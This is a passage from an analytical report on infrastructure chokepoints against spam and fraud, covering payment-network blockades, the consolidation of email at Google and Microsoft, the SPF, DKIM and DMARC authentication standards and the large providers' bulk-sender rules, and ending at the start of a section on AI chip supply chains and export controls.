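Payment companies can also cut off people who have broken no law. Bridy (2015), in *Internet Payment Blockades*, gives the example of WikiLeaks, which published leaked American military and diplomatic documents. In December 2010 PayPal, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to it, although no court had ordered them to or found WikiLeaks guilty of a crime. Its founder, Julian Assange, said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue. Bridy objects that the 2011 agreement between payment companies and brand owners likewise lets private companies decide who has broken the law. A Jotwell review of the article adds that the public cannot judge whether the system is balanced, because so little of it is public.

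A ban can also hurt honest sellers more than dishonest ones. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that card companies refused to serve regulated Canadian pharmacies that required prescriptions, while rogue pharmacies kept their accounts by lying about what they sold. McCoy and colleagues observed a rise in mislabeled payments, which is consistent with EFF's argument. Some customers also valued the unapproved shops. One of them, a retired American in the Philippines, commented on the 2012 Krebs article that he could not afford local prices and relied on mail-order medicines from large Indian manufacturers.

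Banks may respond to the risk of fines by avoiding entire lines of business. Yee warned the Senate that making payment companies liable for infringing sales could discourage banks from accepting small, innocent merchants. She also thought other governments might copy the method. For example, a repressive one could order card networks to stop serving American shops that sold books critical of it.

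*Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010) summarises the main practical argument for acting through intermediaries. Some legal scholars hold that intermediaries are the cheapest place to enforce the law, because they can find wrongdoers on the internet and governments cannot easily do so. The spam cases support this view, since a brand owner could have an account closed within a month, while Microsoft needed a court order and a team of marshals to shut down Rustock.

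Visa's complaint procedure also has some protections that were missing in the WikiLeaks case. Under the current version, set out in Visa's *Report Brand Abuse*, the brand owner must first have tried to stop the merchant directly, and must sign the complaint under penalty of perjury. The merchant can submit evidence that the sales are lawful. If Visa decides there is a genuine dispute, it tells the brand owner to take the matter up with the merchant or the bank. These rules reduce the risk to honest merchants, but Visa still decides what counts as a genuine dispute, and the rules don't protect a merchant whose bank closes the account for some other reason.

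Such account closures have since become a political issue in the United States. *No More Debanking, Part 2* (Bailey, 2025), written for a group that promotes Bitcoin, criticises banks and payment companies for refusing law-abiding customers on their own initiative. In October 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, reported that some of the largest had let political concerns affect whom they served, according to *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political 'Debanking'* (PYMNTS, 2026).

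Payment companies also face pressure to refuse merchants. Lucy (2026), in *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit*, reports that the suit names five payment companies as defendants and could set a precedent for firms that serve prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A company that risks a lawsuit for serving a disputed trade, and criticism from regulators for refusing it, has good reason to want clear legal rules. In 2012, a committee of the European Parliament called for objective criteria for when card networks may refuse a merchant.

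The White House is urging Congress to pass the Credit Card Competition Act, which would require cards from major banks to work on at least two networks (PYMNTS, *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition Act*, 2026). A lawful merchant that one network refused might then reach the same customers through another, but so might an illegal pharmacy, unless both networks enforced similar rules.

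## The move of email to a few large providers

Mailbox providers receive and store email for the recipient, whereas banks and hosting companies serve the spammer. A spammer can't switch to another mailbox provider, because mail for a Gmail user has to go through Google's servers. Many organisations that once ran their own mail servers now use a provider, most often Google or Microsoft. By July 2026, those two received the mail of more than a third of popular domains.

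### How MX records reveal who receives the mail

The MX record for netflix.com names the server aspmx.l.google.com. A sender's mail server looks up the numerical address for that name and delivers the message there. A domain can list several servers in order of preference. Because these records are public, researchers can count how many domains use each provider.

But the server's name can be misleading. The table shows four examples from *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021). In all four, the numerical address belongs to Google.

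| Domain | Server in the MX record | Who receives the mail |
|---|---|---|
| netflix.com | aspmx.l.google.com | Google |
| gsipartners.com | mailhost.gsipartners.com | Google |
| beats24-7.com | mx10.mailspamprotection.com | An email security company |
| jeniustoto.net | ghs.google.com | Nobody |

The mail server for gsipartners.com identifies itself as mx.google.com and presents a valid certificate, a signed proof of identity, for that name, although the server's listed name suggests that gsipartners.com runs it. Identifying the mail provider by who owns the server's numerical address gives the right answer for this domain but the wrong one for beats24-7.com and jeniustoto.net. The security company that handles mail for beats24-7.com uses Google's cloud servers, and the address for jeniustoto.net belongs to a web hosting service that does not accept mail.

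Liu and colleagues therefore relied on a valid certificate if there was one, then on the greeting, and on the MX name only as a last resort. They also checked suspicious cases at the largest providers, because anyone can set up a server to identify itself as Google's. The method failed on 21 of 1,200 test domains that they had classified by hand. Using MX names alone gave the right answer for only 40% of one sample of .com domains. Many web hosting companies give each customer an MX record in the customer's own name, which makes the customer appear to run a mail server.

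Even the better method identifies only the first company to receive the mail. Some organisations route their incoming mail through a security company such as Proofpoint, which filters it and passes it on to Google or Microsoft. In *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*, Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) studied thousands of organisations with mailboxes at Microsoft, and 75% of them had another filter in front. A count of MX records would have credited most of these Microsoft customers to other companies. The proportion is probably lower among organisations in general, since everyone in the study was a customer of Barracuda, which sells such filters.

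### How far email has consolidated

Liu and colleagues followed 93,538 domains that stayed on a list of the million most popular websites from 2017 to 2021.

| Who receives the mail | June 2017 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Five largest companies together | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| The domain's own server | 11.7% | 7.9% |

More than a quarter of the domains that switched from their own mail server to a provider chose Google or Microsoft. Less popular domains used a different mix of providers. In a random sample of .com domains in 2021, the web hosting company GoDaddy handled mail for 29.0%, Google for 9.4% and Microsoft for 5.8%. Microsoft led among American government domains, with 32.1%.

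Berezin (2026) gives a longer series in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, an article on RIPE Labs, a website for network operators. The article uses daily records from OpenINTEL, a Dutch project that looks up the public entries of millions of domains. Among popular domains with an MX record, the share running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% on 18 July 2026. On that date, Google had 21.8% and Microsoft 16.8%, or 38.6% together. Proofpoint was the next largest named provider, with 1.9%.

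The direction of this trend is more reliable than the percentages. Berezin classified domains by comparing their MX names with about 310 known patterns, so a domain such as gsipartners.com could be wrongly counted as self-run. That may be why the 2016 figure is nearly four times what Liu and colleagues found a year later, though the two samples also differed. *The State of Email Infrastructure* (2026), which used a January snapshot of the same OpenINTEL data, listed 25.9% of domains as "Unknown" and another 24% under generic patterns for shared hosting. The shares of Google and Microsoft are more reliable because most of their customers use recognisable MX names.

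The two companies' rate of growth is less certain. Ruohonen (2020), in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery*, found that about 24% of popular domains had an MX record at Google or Microsoft in November 2019. Berezin compared this with the 38.6% and concluded that the share had risen by roughly two percentage points a year. But Liu and colleagues found shares of 34.1% in 2017 and 39.3% in 2021, both well above 24%. Ruohonen's list was much longer and included subdomains, so part of the apparent rise probably comes from comparing different lists. In the fixed group of domains that Liu and colleagues followed, the share rose by 1.3 points a year.

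Some published figures are much higher. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) puts Google's share at 34% of all domains with generic endings such as .com, and Google and Microsoft's combined share at over 60% of the top million. The 34% seems to count MX records rather than domains, and Google's customers often list five servers. The most common Google server appeared at 9.6 million domains, about 12% of the 81 million that had an MX record. The 60% counts a domain twice if it lists servers under both google.com and googlemail.com, as Twitter's did.

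Consolidation has also gone further in some countries than in others. Google and Microsoft handled mail for 65% of the popular Brazilian domains in the 2021 study, but had little presence in China, where Tencent led. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025) examined the national domains of Estonia, France, Sweden, Switzerland and Slovakia. The five largest providers' share ranged from 29.1% in Slovakia to 70.1% in Estonia, and the largest provider in each country was a local company. Microsoft's share nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025 in the three countries with data for the whole period.

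### Domains, mailboxes and messages

These counts give every domain the same weight, so gmail.com, with all its users, counts no more than the unused domain of a business that closed years ago. The French hosting company OVH sets up an MX record whenever a customer registers a domain, even if the customer only wants a website. Toorop points out in *Who is "really" running email?* that this helps make OVH the largest email provider for French domains by such counts. Other domains receive no mail at all, including 26% of the 30 million in DNSArchive's *State of Email DNS 2026* (2026).

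Toorop tried to measure use instead, by counting MX lookups at the Amsterdam site of Quad9, a public service that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Microsoft's servers accounted for 14.6% of the lookups, Google's for 11.1% and Yahoo's for 7.8%. In another 14.4%, the mail server's name belonged to the recipient's own domain. Yahoo's share is much larger here than in counts of domains, presumably because so many people share its few domains.

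But the number of lookups doesn't match the number of messages either. A mail server can store the answer to one lookup for a while and send thousands of messages to Gmail, whereas a spammer working through a list of small domains needs a lookup for each. The method therefore probably understates the largest providers' share of email. Most of the lookups also came from Europe.

For *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, Li, Lu and colleagues obtained the delivery records of 2.4 billion emails that reached customers of Coremail, a Chinese email company, between May and November 2024. Each server that handles an email adds a line to its header, so the researchers could reconstruct the route. They kept 105 million legitimate emails that had passed through at least one intermediate server on the way out. Microsoft had handled about 70% of them.

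This is strong evidence that much business mail depends on Microsoft, but weak evidence about email as a whole. The 105 million messages were only 4% of the original records, and all went to customers of one Chinese company. Google's servers handled 0.6%, far below Google's share of domains. None of these studies measured what share of the world's mailboxes or messages the two companies handle.

### How concentration could reduce spam

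A large provider has more data for detecting attacks. If a campaign sends one message to each of a thousand small companies, no single company has much evidence of it, but a provider that serves all of them can see the pattern. Luo and colleagues tested a version of this idea at Barracuda with a filter that kept a running count of how much phishing and how much ordinary mail each network had recently sent to Barracuda's customers. Over four and a half months, it caught attacks that the company's existing filters had missed, raising the number identified by 3–5%. A small business would receive too little mail to keep such counts up to date.

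One decision at a large provider also affects many users. *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors* (2026) found that 1,714 of the British mail servers it examined were at Microsoft, and that none of these supported the tested forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Microsoft could upgrade them all with one change, but its customers had to wait until it did. A new spam filter, or a mistake in one, spreads in the same way.

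The third advantage is bargaining power. A small company that demands more of senders will mostly lose mail it wanted. Google, for example, can require bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from, because most businesses need to reach Gmail users.

### Whether it did reduce spam

Moving mailboxes to providers with better filters probably has a modest direct effect on spam. Suppose Google and Microsoft blocked all spam, everyone else's filters stayed the same, and the two companies' share of mailboxes rose from 24% to 38.6%. The share of mailboxes still exposed would fall from 76% to 61.4%, and the spam reaching people would fall by 19%. With the smaller rise that Liu and colleagues measured, it would fall by 8%. Halving the amount of spam that filters let through everywhere would have a much larger effect. Moving mailboxes would reduce spam further if mailboxes moved faster than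 domains, or if lower earnings persuaded spammers to give up.

The timing doesn't settle the question. Spam volume fell most steeply in 2010 and 2011, several years before the data on consolidation begin. The large providers' filters were also already good in 2008, when Gmail and Hotmail kept nearly all of the Storm botnet's messages out of the inbox.

Spam also caused some of the consolidation. In *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, Nottingham argues that increasingly complex defences against spam have made it harder to run a mail server, which gives organisations a reason to pay someone else to do it. In *Not that Simple*, Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues count nearly 500 technical documents on email and its security, up from fewer than 100 two decades earlier. If organisations move to Google because of spam, a simple comparison of spam levels and market shares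 can't show how the move affected spam.

None of these studies isolates the effect of consolidation on spam. A good test would compare the spam that reached similar organisations before and after some of them moved to a large provider. Comparing organisations that use Google or Microsoft with those that run their own servers would not be enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The study by Luo and colleagues illustrates the problem. In January 2020, the organisations without an extra filter received 55,515 phishing emails, and an equally large random sample of organisations with one received 54,871. The filters may still have helped, because organisations that attract more attacks may be more likely to buy one, and the counts include phishing that Microsoft had already put in the spam folder.

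Much of any benefit from the move to a few large providers came from content filtering on a larger scale, with more data and more users for each filter. Google still has to decide which messages are spam, and spammers can still try to disguise them. By contrast, a bank that closes a spammer's merchant account stops every sale through it, however the spam is worded. Only the large providers' power to set terms for senders resembles the action against banks, so this case does not clearly favour acting on infrastructure over detecting spam.

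### What it costs small senders

A large provider that wrongly rejects a small server's mail can cut that server's users off from many of the people they write to. The provider hardly notices the loss, and the server's operator has "little recourse", as Nottingham puts it. On a mailing list for network operators, Robert (2025) blamed "arbitrary restrictions from the big providers" for making it too hard to run one's own email.

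Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for his family, described the problem in a comment on Berezin's article. Google usually marked his mail as spam, and Hotmail told him he was on a block list. He hesitated to adopt a stricter authentication policy for fear of making things worse. Berezin replied that a message like Hotmail's almost always refers to Microsoft's internal list, which outsiders cannot check, unlike a public blacklist.

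Senders can use an online form to ask Microsoft to take them off the list. According to Berezin, some get no answer or only a standard reply, but Microsoft does remove small senders when the process works. Visa waits for a signed complaint before it acts against a merchant, but a mail provider can block a sender first and leave it to find out why.

Jan Schaumann, who wrote the APNIC article, thinks Google and Microsoft run and secure email much better than most of their customers could. Attacks in 2021 give his view some support. The attackers used flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's software for organisations that run their own mail servers, to break into at least 30,000 American organisations.

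### Shared failures and shared rules

An outage at a large provider, though, affects all its users at once. In December 2020 a worldwide outage at Google took down Gmail along with most of the company's other services. A mail server that gets no answer normally keeps the message and tries again later, so a short outage delays more mail than it loses. Berezin writes that email has no graceful fallback and that a rejected message "is simply gone", but this applies to rejections, not to messages waiting to be retried.

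Faults that cause rejections can therefore do more harm than an outage, and they are harder to notice. Hager and Petrlic investigated why providers sometimes refused mail that had passed every authentication requirement, and traced the failures to the system that stores domains' public entries. Some large organisations had added so many entries that the system's answers became very long, and Microsoft's email service did not handle long answers properly. This weakness could stop those organisations' mail from reaching any of the service's customers.

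Customers also depend on the provider's policies and the laws that bind it. American authorities can compel Google and Microsoft to hand over email wherever it is stored, including the mail of the many Brazilian companies that use them. A customer who objects can switch providers by changing the MX record, though moving years of stored mail takes more work. People who write to Gmail users cannot choose which provider receives their messages.

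### Spam from the large providers themselves

Spammers can also use the large companies' own networks. Luo and colleagues traced more than 800,000 phishing emails that reached business accounts in three months of 2020 and 2021. Over a third came from highly reputable networks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, which recipients can't safely block because they mostly send legitimate mail. Much of the rest came from networks that sent almost nothing but phishing. Recipients can safely block those, although attackers moved between them.

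Blocking individual addresses also has drawbacks. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research that found cloud addresses stayed on blacklists for an average of 20 to 30 days after sending spam. During that time, the cloud company may give the address to another customer, and providers that use the blacklist will refuse that customer's legitimate mail.

Attackers can also exploit the trust between large companies. Li and colleagues describe a phishing campaign that began around January 2024 and averaged 3 million emails a day. The attackers sent messages in other companies' names through Microsoft's servers to Proofpoint, which handled those companies' outgoing mail. Proofpoint's servers accepted the messages because they came from Microsoft's addresses, and passed them on as if the companies had written them.

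The company whose network the spammer uses is much better placed to act, because it can suspend one account without blocking anyone else, as Microsoft could when Rustock's bots sent spam through Hotmail. But it has to find the account first, and the spammer can open or steal another.

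## Sender authentication and the rules Google, Yahoo and Microsoft imposed

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their mail came from, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. Many more domains now publish the necessary records, and Gmail users receive much less unauthenticated mail. The effect on spam is harder to judge, because a spammer can prove ownership of a domain as easily as anyone else.

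### Why anyone could write any sender's name

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server gives the envelope address when it connects to the recipient's mail server, which reports failed deliveries to that address. The recipient normally sees only the address in the "From" line, which is part of the message itself. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the designers of email's delivery system in the 1980s built in little security. A sender could put any address in either place, much as anyone can write a false return address on a letter.

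Mail servers can't refuse every message in which the two addresses differ, because some of them are legitimate. When a shop pays another company to send its newsletter, the "From" line may show the shop's address while the envelope contains the other company's domain.

### A genuine message and a forged one

Three techniques, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a mail server check the sender. All three rely on entries that a domain's owner publishes alongside the MX record. Suppose a bank owns bank.example and emails its customers from alerts@bank.example. A spammer who owns pills.example sends the same customers a message with the bank's address in the "From" line.

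With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list for the domain in the envelope and checks whether the connecting server is on it. The bank's message passes, and so does the spammer's, because he put pills.example in the envelope and listed his own server for that domain. SPF would have caught him only if he had put the bank's domain in the envelope too.

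With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature in the name of a domain. The receiving server fetches that domain's public key to verify the signature. A valid signature also shows that nobody has altered the text or the signed header lines. A spammer can't sign as bank.example without the bank's private key, but he can add a valid signature for a domain he controls, such as pills.example.

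DMARC connects these results to the address the recipient sees. The receiving server compares the domain in the "From" line with the domains that passed SPF or DKIM, and one match is enough. By default, a subdomain such as mail.bank.example also counts as a match. The bank's message passes, and the spammer's fails because pills.example is not the bank's domain.

| | Genuine message | Forged message |
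|---|---|---|
| Visible sender | alerts@bank.example | alerts@bank.example |
| Domain in the envelope | bank.example | pills.example |
| SPF | Pass, for bank.example | Pass, for pills.example |
| DKIM | Valid signature of bank.example | Valid signature of pills.example |
| DMARC | Pass | Fail |

In its DMARC record, the bank also states how it wants receiving servers to treat messages that fail. It can choose "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat as suspicious, which usually means the junk folder) or "reject" (refuse the message), but receiving servers don't have to comply. The bank can also request regular reports on all mail that uses its domain, which help it find forgeries and mistakes in its own settings.

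### How forwarding and mailing lists break the checks

The current technical standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), gives the example of a bank customer who uses a forwarding address from his old university. The bank's message reaches his real mailbox from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually remains valid because the university has not changed the message. The standard therefore tells domain owners with a policy of "reject" not to rely on SPF alone.

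Mailing lists cause more trouble because many add a footer or a subject-line tag, which invalidates the signature, and they send from their own servers. If the author's domain has a policy of "reject", subscribers' mail servers may refuse the message. The list's software may then treat those subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list, even though the addresses still work.

Herr and Levine therefore advise against publishing "reject" for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. They also forbid receiving servers to refuse a message solely because of that policy. But they concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail, and doubt their advice will change this. Mailing lists have adapted by replacing the author's address in the "From" line, often with the list's own.

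A technique called ARC lets a forwarder record the results of the checks it made before changing a message. Google asks forwarders to use it and Microsoft recommends it, but according to Herr and Levine, no such method is widely used.

### The 2026 standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published a new version of DMARC on 20 May 2026. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) describes the three documents that make up the new version, one on the core method and two on reports. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of formal approval, while the previous version was for information only.

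The basic checks remain the same, but the new version drops an option that let domain owners apply their policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Länge and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around a partial policy by sending more emails. Owners can now ask receivers to treat the whole policy as a test instead. They can also set a separate policy for subdomains that do not exist, because forgers can invent them.

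The working group considered removing SPF from DMARC but did not reach agreement. Many domain owners have listed very large networks as permitted senders, so an outsider who can send from one of those networks may pass as the owner.

### Slow voluntary adoption

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) compares surveys of the million most popular websites. In 2014, 36.7% had an SPF record and 0.5% a DMARC record. By 2018, SPF had reached 49.2%, but DMARC only 5.1%.

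Publishing a DMARC record takes minutes, but enforcing a policy takes much more work. The domain's owner has to find every service that sends mail in the domain's name and correct its settings. Herr and Levine write that this can require many months of reading reports. The owner also risks losing genuine mail, while much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere who would otherwise have received forged messages. As long as few domains used DMARC, a mail provider could not refuse mail that lacked it.

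DMARC adoption was much faster when a government ordered it. In 2017 the US government told its civilian agencies to adopt DMARC and to move to a policy of "reject" within a year. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of several countries' rules, adoption rose from about 14% to over 91% within 18 months. No government can order every domain owner in the world to do the same, but almost all of them want their mail to reach Gmail users, which gives Google leverage over them.

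### What the large providers required

In 2022 Google began to require some form of authentication from everyone who sent mail to Gmail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users then fell by 75%. The October 2023 post also announced stricter rules for bulk senders.

The table compares Google's rules with Microsoft's. It draws on Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* and *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*.

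| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2023 | April 2025 |
| Took effect | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages in a day | 5,000 messages in a day |
| SPF and DKIM | Both must pass, and one must match the visible sender | Both must pass, and one must match the visible sender |
| DMARC policy | At least "none" | At least "none" |
| Complaints | Below 0.3% | No fixed limit |
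| Unsubscribing | One click, for marketing mail | A working link recommended |
| Mailboxes covered | Personal Gmail accounts | Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live |

Yahoo introduced its rules together with Google but did not specify how many messages make an organisation a bulk sender. Marcel Becker of Yahoo told Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, that any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself one. Google counts mail from a domain and all its subdomains together, and a domain that reaches its threshold once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Apple turned its advice to bulk senders into requirements shortly before Microsoft's announcement, according to Spam Resource's *Cinco de Microsoft is here* (2025).

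Google enforced its rules in stages. According to HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection*, Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of non-compliant messages, then began gradually rejecting such messages in April 2024. In November 2025 it began rejecting more messages, both temporarily and permanently.

Microsoft gave senders much less time. It announced its rules on 2 April 2025, about a month before they took effect, and planned to send failing messages to the junk folder at first. On 29 April it decided to reject them instead. It wanted to avoid confusion about why a message was in the junk folder, according to a statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. Rejections began on 5 May, as BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported.

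Both companies demand SPF and DKIM, although a message can pass DMARC with either one. Spam Resource's *SPF fail, DKIM pass, DMARC pass* (2025) discusses a bulk message that Microsoft rejected for failing SPF even though it passed DKIM and DMARC, which confused the sender. Requiring SPF causes problems for forwarded mail, which often fails it. Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from the requirement that the SPF or DKIM domain match the visible sender's.

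The rules do not cover the mailboxes that Google and Microsoft run for organisations, although those mailboxes account for most of the domains in the market shares given earlier. The companies' power over senders comes mainly from personal accounts. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024).

When a reader asked about business mailboxes, Microsoft answered that organisations have complex mail arrangements that can break DMARC. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025), another reader objected that senders' arrangements are equally complex and called the deadline absurdly short. The objection is fair, although most large senders had already been given more than a year to meet Google's similar requirements. Some may not have known about Google's requirements, since 36.9% of the senders in a Mailgun survey were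 unfamiliar with them.

### The complaint limit and one-click unsubscribe

Authentication shows who sent a message but not whether anybody wanted it, so Google also relies on its users' judgment. Each day it calculates how often recipients report a sender's mail as spam, and it tells bulk senders to keep that rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages, those rates equal 5 and 15 complaints.

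A complaint rate above 0.1% already reduces a sender's chance of reaching the inbox, and the chance falls further as the rate rises, with no sudden drop at 0.3%. Above 0.3%, the sender also can't ask Google for help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that limit for seven days in a row. An honest company may badly need that help, but a spammer is unlikely to ask for it, so the loss of inbox delivery hurts spammers more.

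One-click unsubscribe gives annoyed recipients an alternative to the spam button. The sender includes a web address in the message's header, and Gmail can show an unsubscribe button next to the sender's name. When the recipient clicks it, Gmail sends a request to that address, and the sender has two days to remove the recipient from the list. An ordinary link at the bottom of the message does not meet the requirement. Receipts, password resets and similar messages are exempt.

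Google does not reject marketing mail that lacks the button, but the sender again loses access to help. The rule therefore mostly affects companies that care about their standing with Google. It probably reduces unwanted mail from lawful businesses more than criminal spam.

### What the rules achieved

Google reported around October 2024 that Gmail users had received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a reduction of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders were following good security practices. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these figures from a Forbes article. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also counted 2.5 million domains that newly set up authentication or a DMARC record in the first 60 days of that year.

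The 65% drop followed the 75% drop from Google's earlier rule. If both figures measure the same thing and nothing else changed, less than a tenth of the original unauthenticated mail remained.

These changes are large, but they do not measure spam. The count of unauthenticated mail falls when Google turns away a forger, and also when an honest company corrects its settings and keeps sending the same newsletter. Google's figures do not separate the two. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023, so 265 billion is about what it blocked in 18 days.

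According to Wen, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Wen credits new security features, including a language model trained on spam and phishing that blocked 20% more spam than before. The new sender rules may have contributed, but their effect can't be separated from that of better content filtering.

### Records that ask for nothing

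The rules required a DMARC record but not an enforced policy, and many owners did only the minimum. In July 2026 Berezin found DMARC records for 458,467 of the million most popular domains. Only 46.9% of these had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject" that applied to all failing messages, which is about 215,000 domains, or roughly a fifth of the million.

The most common record contained only a policy of "none". Berezin found it at 58,064 domains, and the same text without its final semicolon at another 32,682. A policy of "none" can be a sensible first step while the owner studies the reports, but these records do not request any. They make up more than a third of the records without full enforcement, and Berezin concludes that they protect nobody.

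Less popular organisations show a similar pattern. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined 129 organisations in March 2026 and found that 29% had no DMARC record and 31% had a policy of "none".

The share of records with an enforced policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days before Berezin's snapshot. About 4,300 new records without enforcement would produce the same fall, so it does not mean that owners were abandoning enforcement. Enforcement seems to have grown over a longer period, since Länge and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which almost 75% of records had a policy of "none", though the samples may differ.

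The 46.9% also understates how well the rules protect people with personal accounts at the large providers. Once a domain counts as a bulk sender, Microsoft expects every message that claims to come from it to pass the checks. A message forged to look like it came from a large bank should therefore fail at Outlook.com even if the bank's policy is "none". Smaller domains and business mailboxes do not get this protection.

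Not every domain should have a policy of "reject", because that policy damages mailing lists. Microsoft said it required only "none" because it wanted to move towards stricter authentication without causing major disruption. A stricter order worked for the American agencies, but they answered to a government and had a year to comply.

### Genuine mail that fails

A receiver that refuses all unauthenticated mail will lose some genuine messages, such as those from a small organisation that has never set up DKIM or a company that forgot to list a new supplier's servers.

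Even correctly signed mail can fail the signature check. Hager and Petrlic (2026), in *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, sent 109,649 identical test emails over four months to accounts at Google and Microsoft, all of which should have passed. They varied the DKIM key length and the company that hosted the domain's DNS records, and counted how often the check ended in a temporary error. All the errors occurred at Microsoft.

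| Key length | Entries stored at Amazon | Entries stored at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | None | None |
| 2,048 bits | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4,096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

A longer key is harder to break but makes the answer to a lookup longer. Amazon's answers also contain extra information, which pushed those with a 2,048-bit key over an old limit of 512 bytes. Hager and Petrlic traced the errors to Microsoft's poor handling of answers above that limit. Google recommends 2,048-bit keys, so a sender who followed that advice and stored its entries at Amazon could have trouble delivering mail to Microsoft's customers.

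An error in the signature check does not always cause a message to be lost, because the message can still pass DMARC through SPF. But forwarded messages often depend on the signature alone. The errors also give senders a reason to use shorter, less secure keys.

### Spam that passes

A spammer who owns pills.example can publish an SPF list, a DKIM key and a DMARC record for it, and mail from that domain can then pass every check. The study of spam purchases found that a new domain can cost less than a dollar. Herr and Levine stress that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the message, not that the message is safe or welcome.

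DMARC doesn't cover two other ways to impersonate a bank. Fraudsters can register a domain similar to the bank's, such as bank-alerts.example, and authenticate that. They can also write the bank's name in the part of the "From" line meant for a person's name, next to an unrelated address.

Spammers can also pass these checks by using somebody else's account. *Semantic Superiority vs. Forensic Efficiency* (2025), a study of fraudulent business emails, notes that messages from a supplier's hijacked account can pass SPF and DKIM. Messages from Rustock's bots, which logged in to Hotmail accounts, could also pass today because they came from Hotmail's servers. When Microsoft announced its rules, it acknowledged that no system could stop all spam.

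The rules do make it harder for spammers to put a different well-known company in the "From" line of every message, which they could once do without worrying about the consequences. To reach the inbox reliably, they increasingly need their own domains, which they have to replace as complaints accumulate.

To send Gmail a million messages a day while staying under the bulk threshold of 5,000 per domain, a spammer would also need slightly more than 200 domains. If each domain cost $1 and lasted six days, the domains would cost about $33 per million messages, whereas the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign would have earned an affiliate only about $3 per million. That cost would make untargeted advertising unprofitable, but it would be negligible for a fraudster who expects thousands of dollars from one victim. A spammer can also avoid the cost by using fewer domains and following the bulk rules,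 for as long as complaints stay low.

### How authentication helps filters

Authentication is mainly valuable because it lets a filter keep a reliable record of each domain's behaviour. A mail provider can count complaints about messages that really came from bank.example and leave out the forgeries. Without authentication, a forger's spam could damage the bank's reputation, and the bank's good reputation could help the forger. In Herr and Levine's account, a receiver can judge the messages that pass as a single stream, and a message that fails should not count against the domain.

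A domain's reputation also stays with its owner when the owner changes servers or hires another company to send the mail, whereas a numerical address's reputation can pass to an innocent customer, as with the blacklisted cloud addresses mentioned earlier.

Authentication therefore supplements content filtering rather than replacing it. The filter still needs users' complaints, the text of the message and other clues to classify mail from a domain on which it has little information.

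Reputation also makes a domain harder to replace than its price suggests. Google tells new senders to start with small volumes and increase them gradually, because it may slow or refuse their mail if the volume jumps suddenly. A spammer can buy a new domain in minutes, but it usually comes without a history of sending mail that people wanted. He can build that history, steal an account at a domain that already has one, or use each new domain only briefly, before complaints accumulate.

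For this to work, filters have to treat unfamiliar domains with some suspicion. If they fully trusted every new domain, a spammer who abandoned one would lose only the purchase price. But an honest business with its first domain has no history either, so it has to go through the same slow start.

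## AI chips as a chokepoint

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models need. One Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of those chips. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to keep the best chips from China. By 2026 China had far less computing power than the United States, although smugglers had probably brought in hundreds of thousands of banned chips.

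### Who makes AI chips

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that can print this way. Three other companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and TSMC joins the two in a single package.

Most of the figures below come from *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. The packaging figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

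| Stage | Suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML | All |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | Nearly all leading AI chips |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Essentially all |
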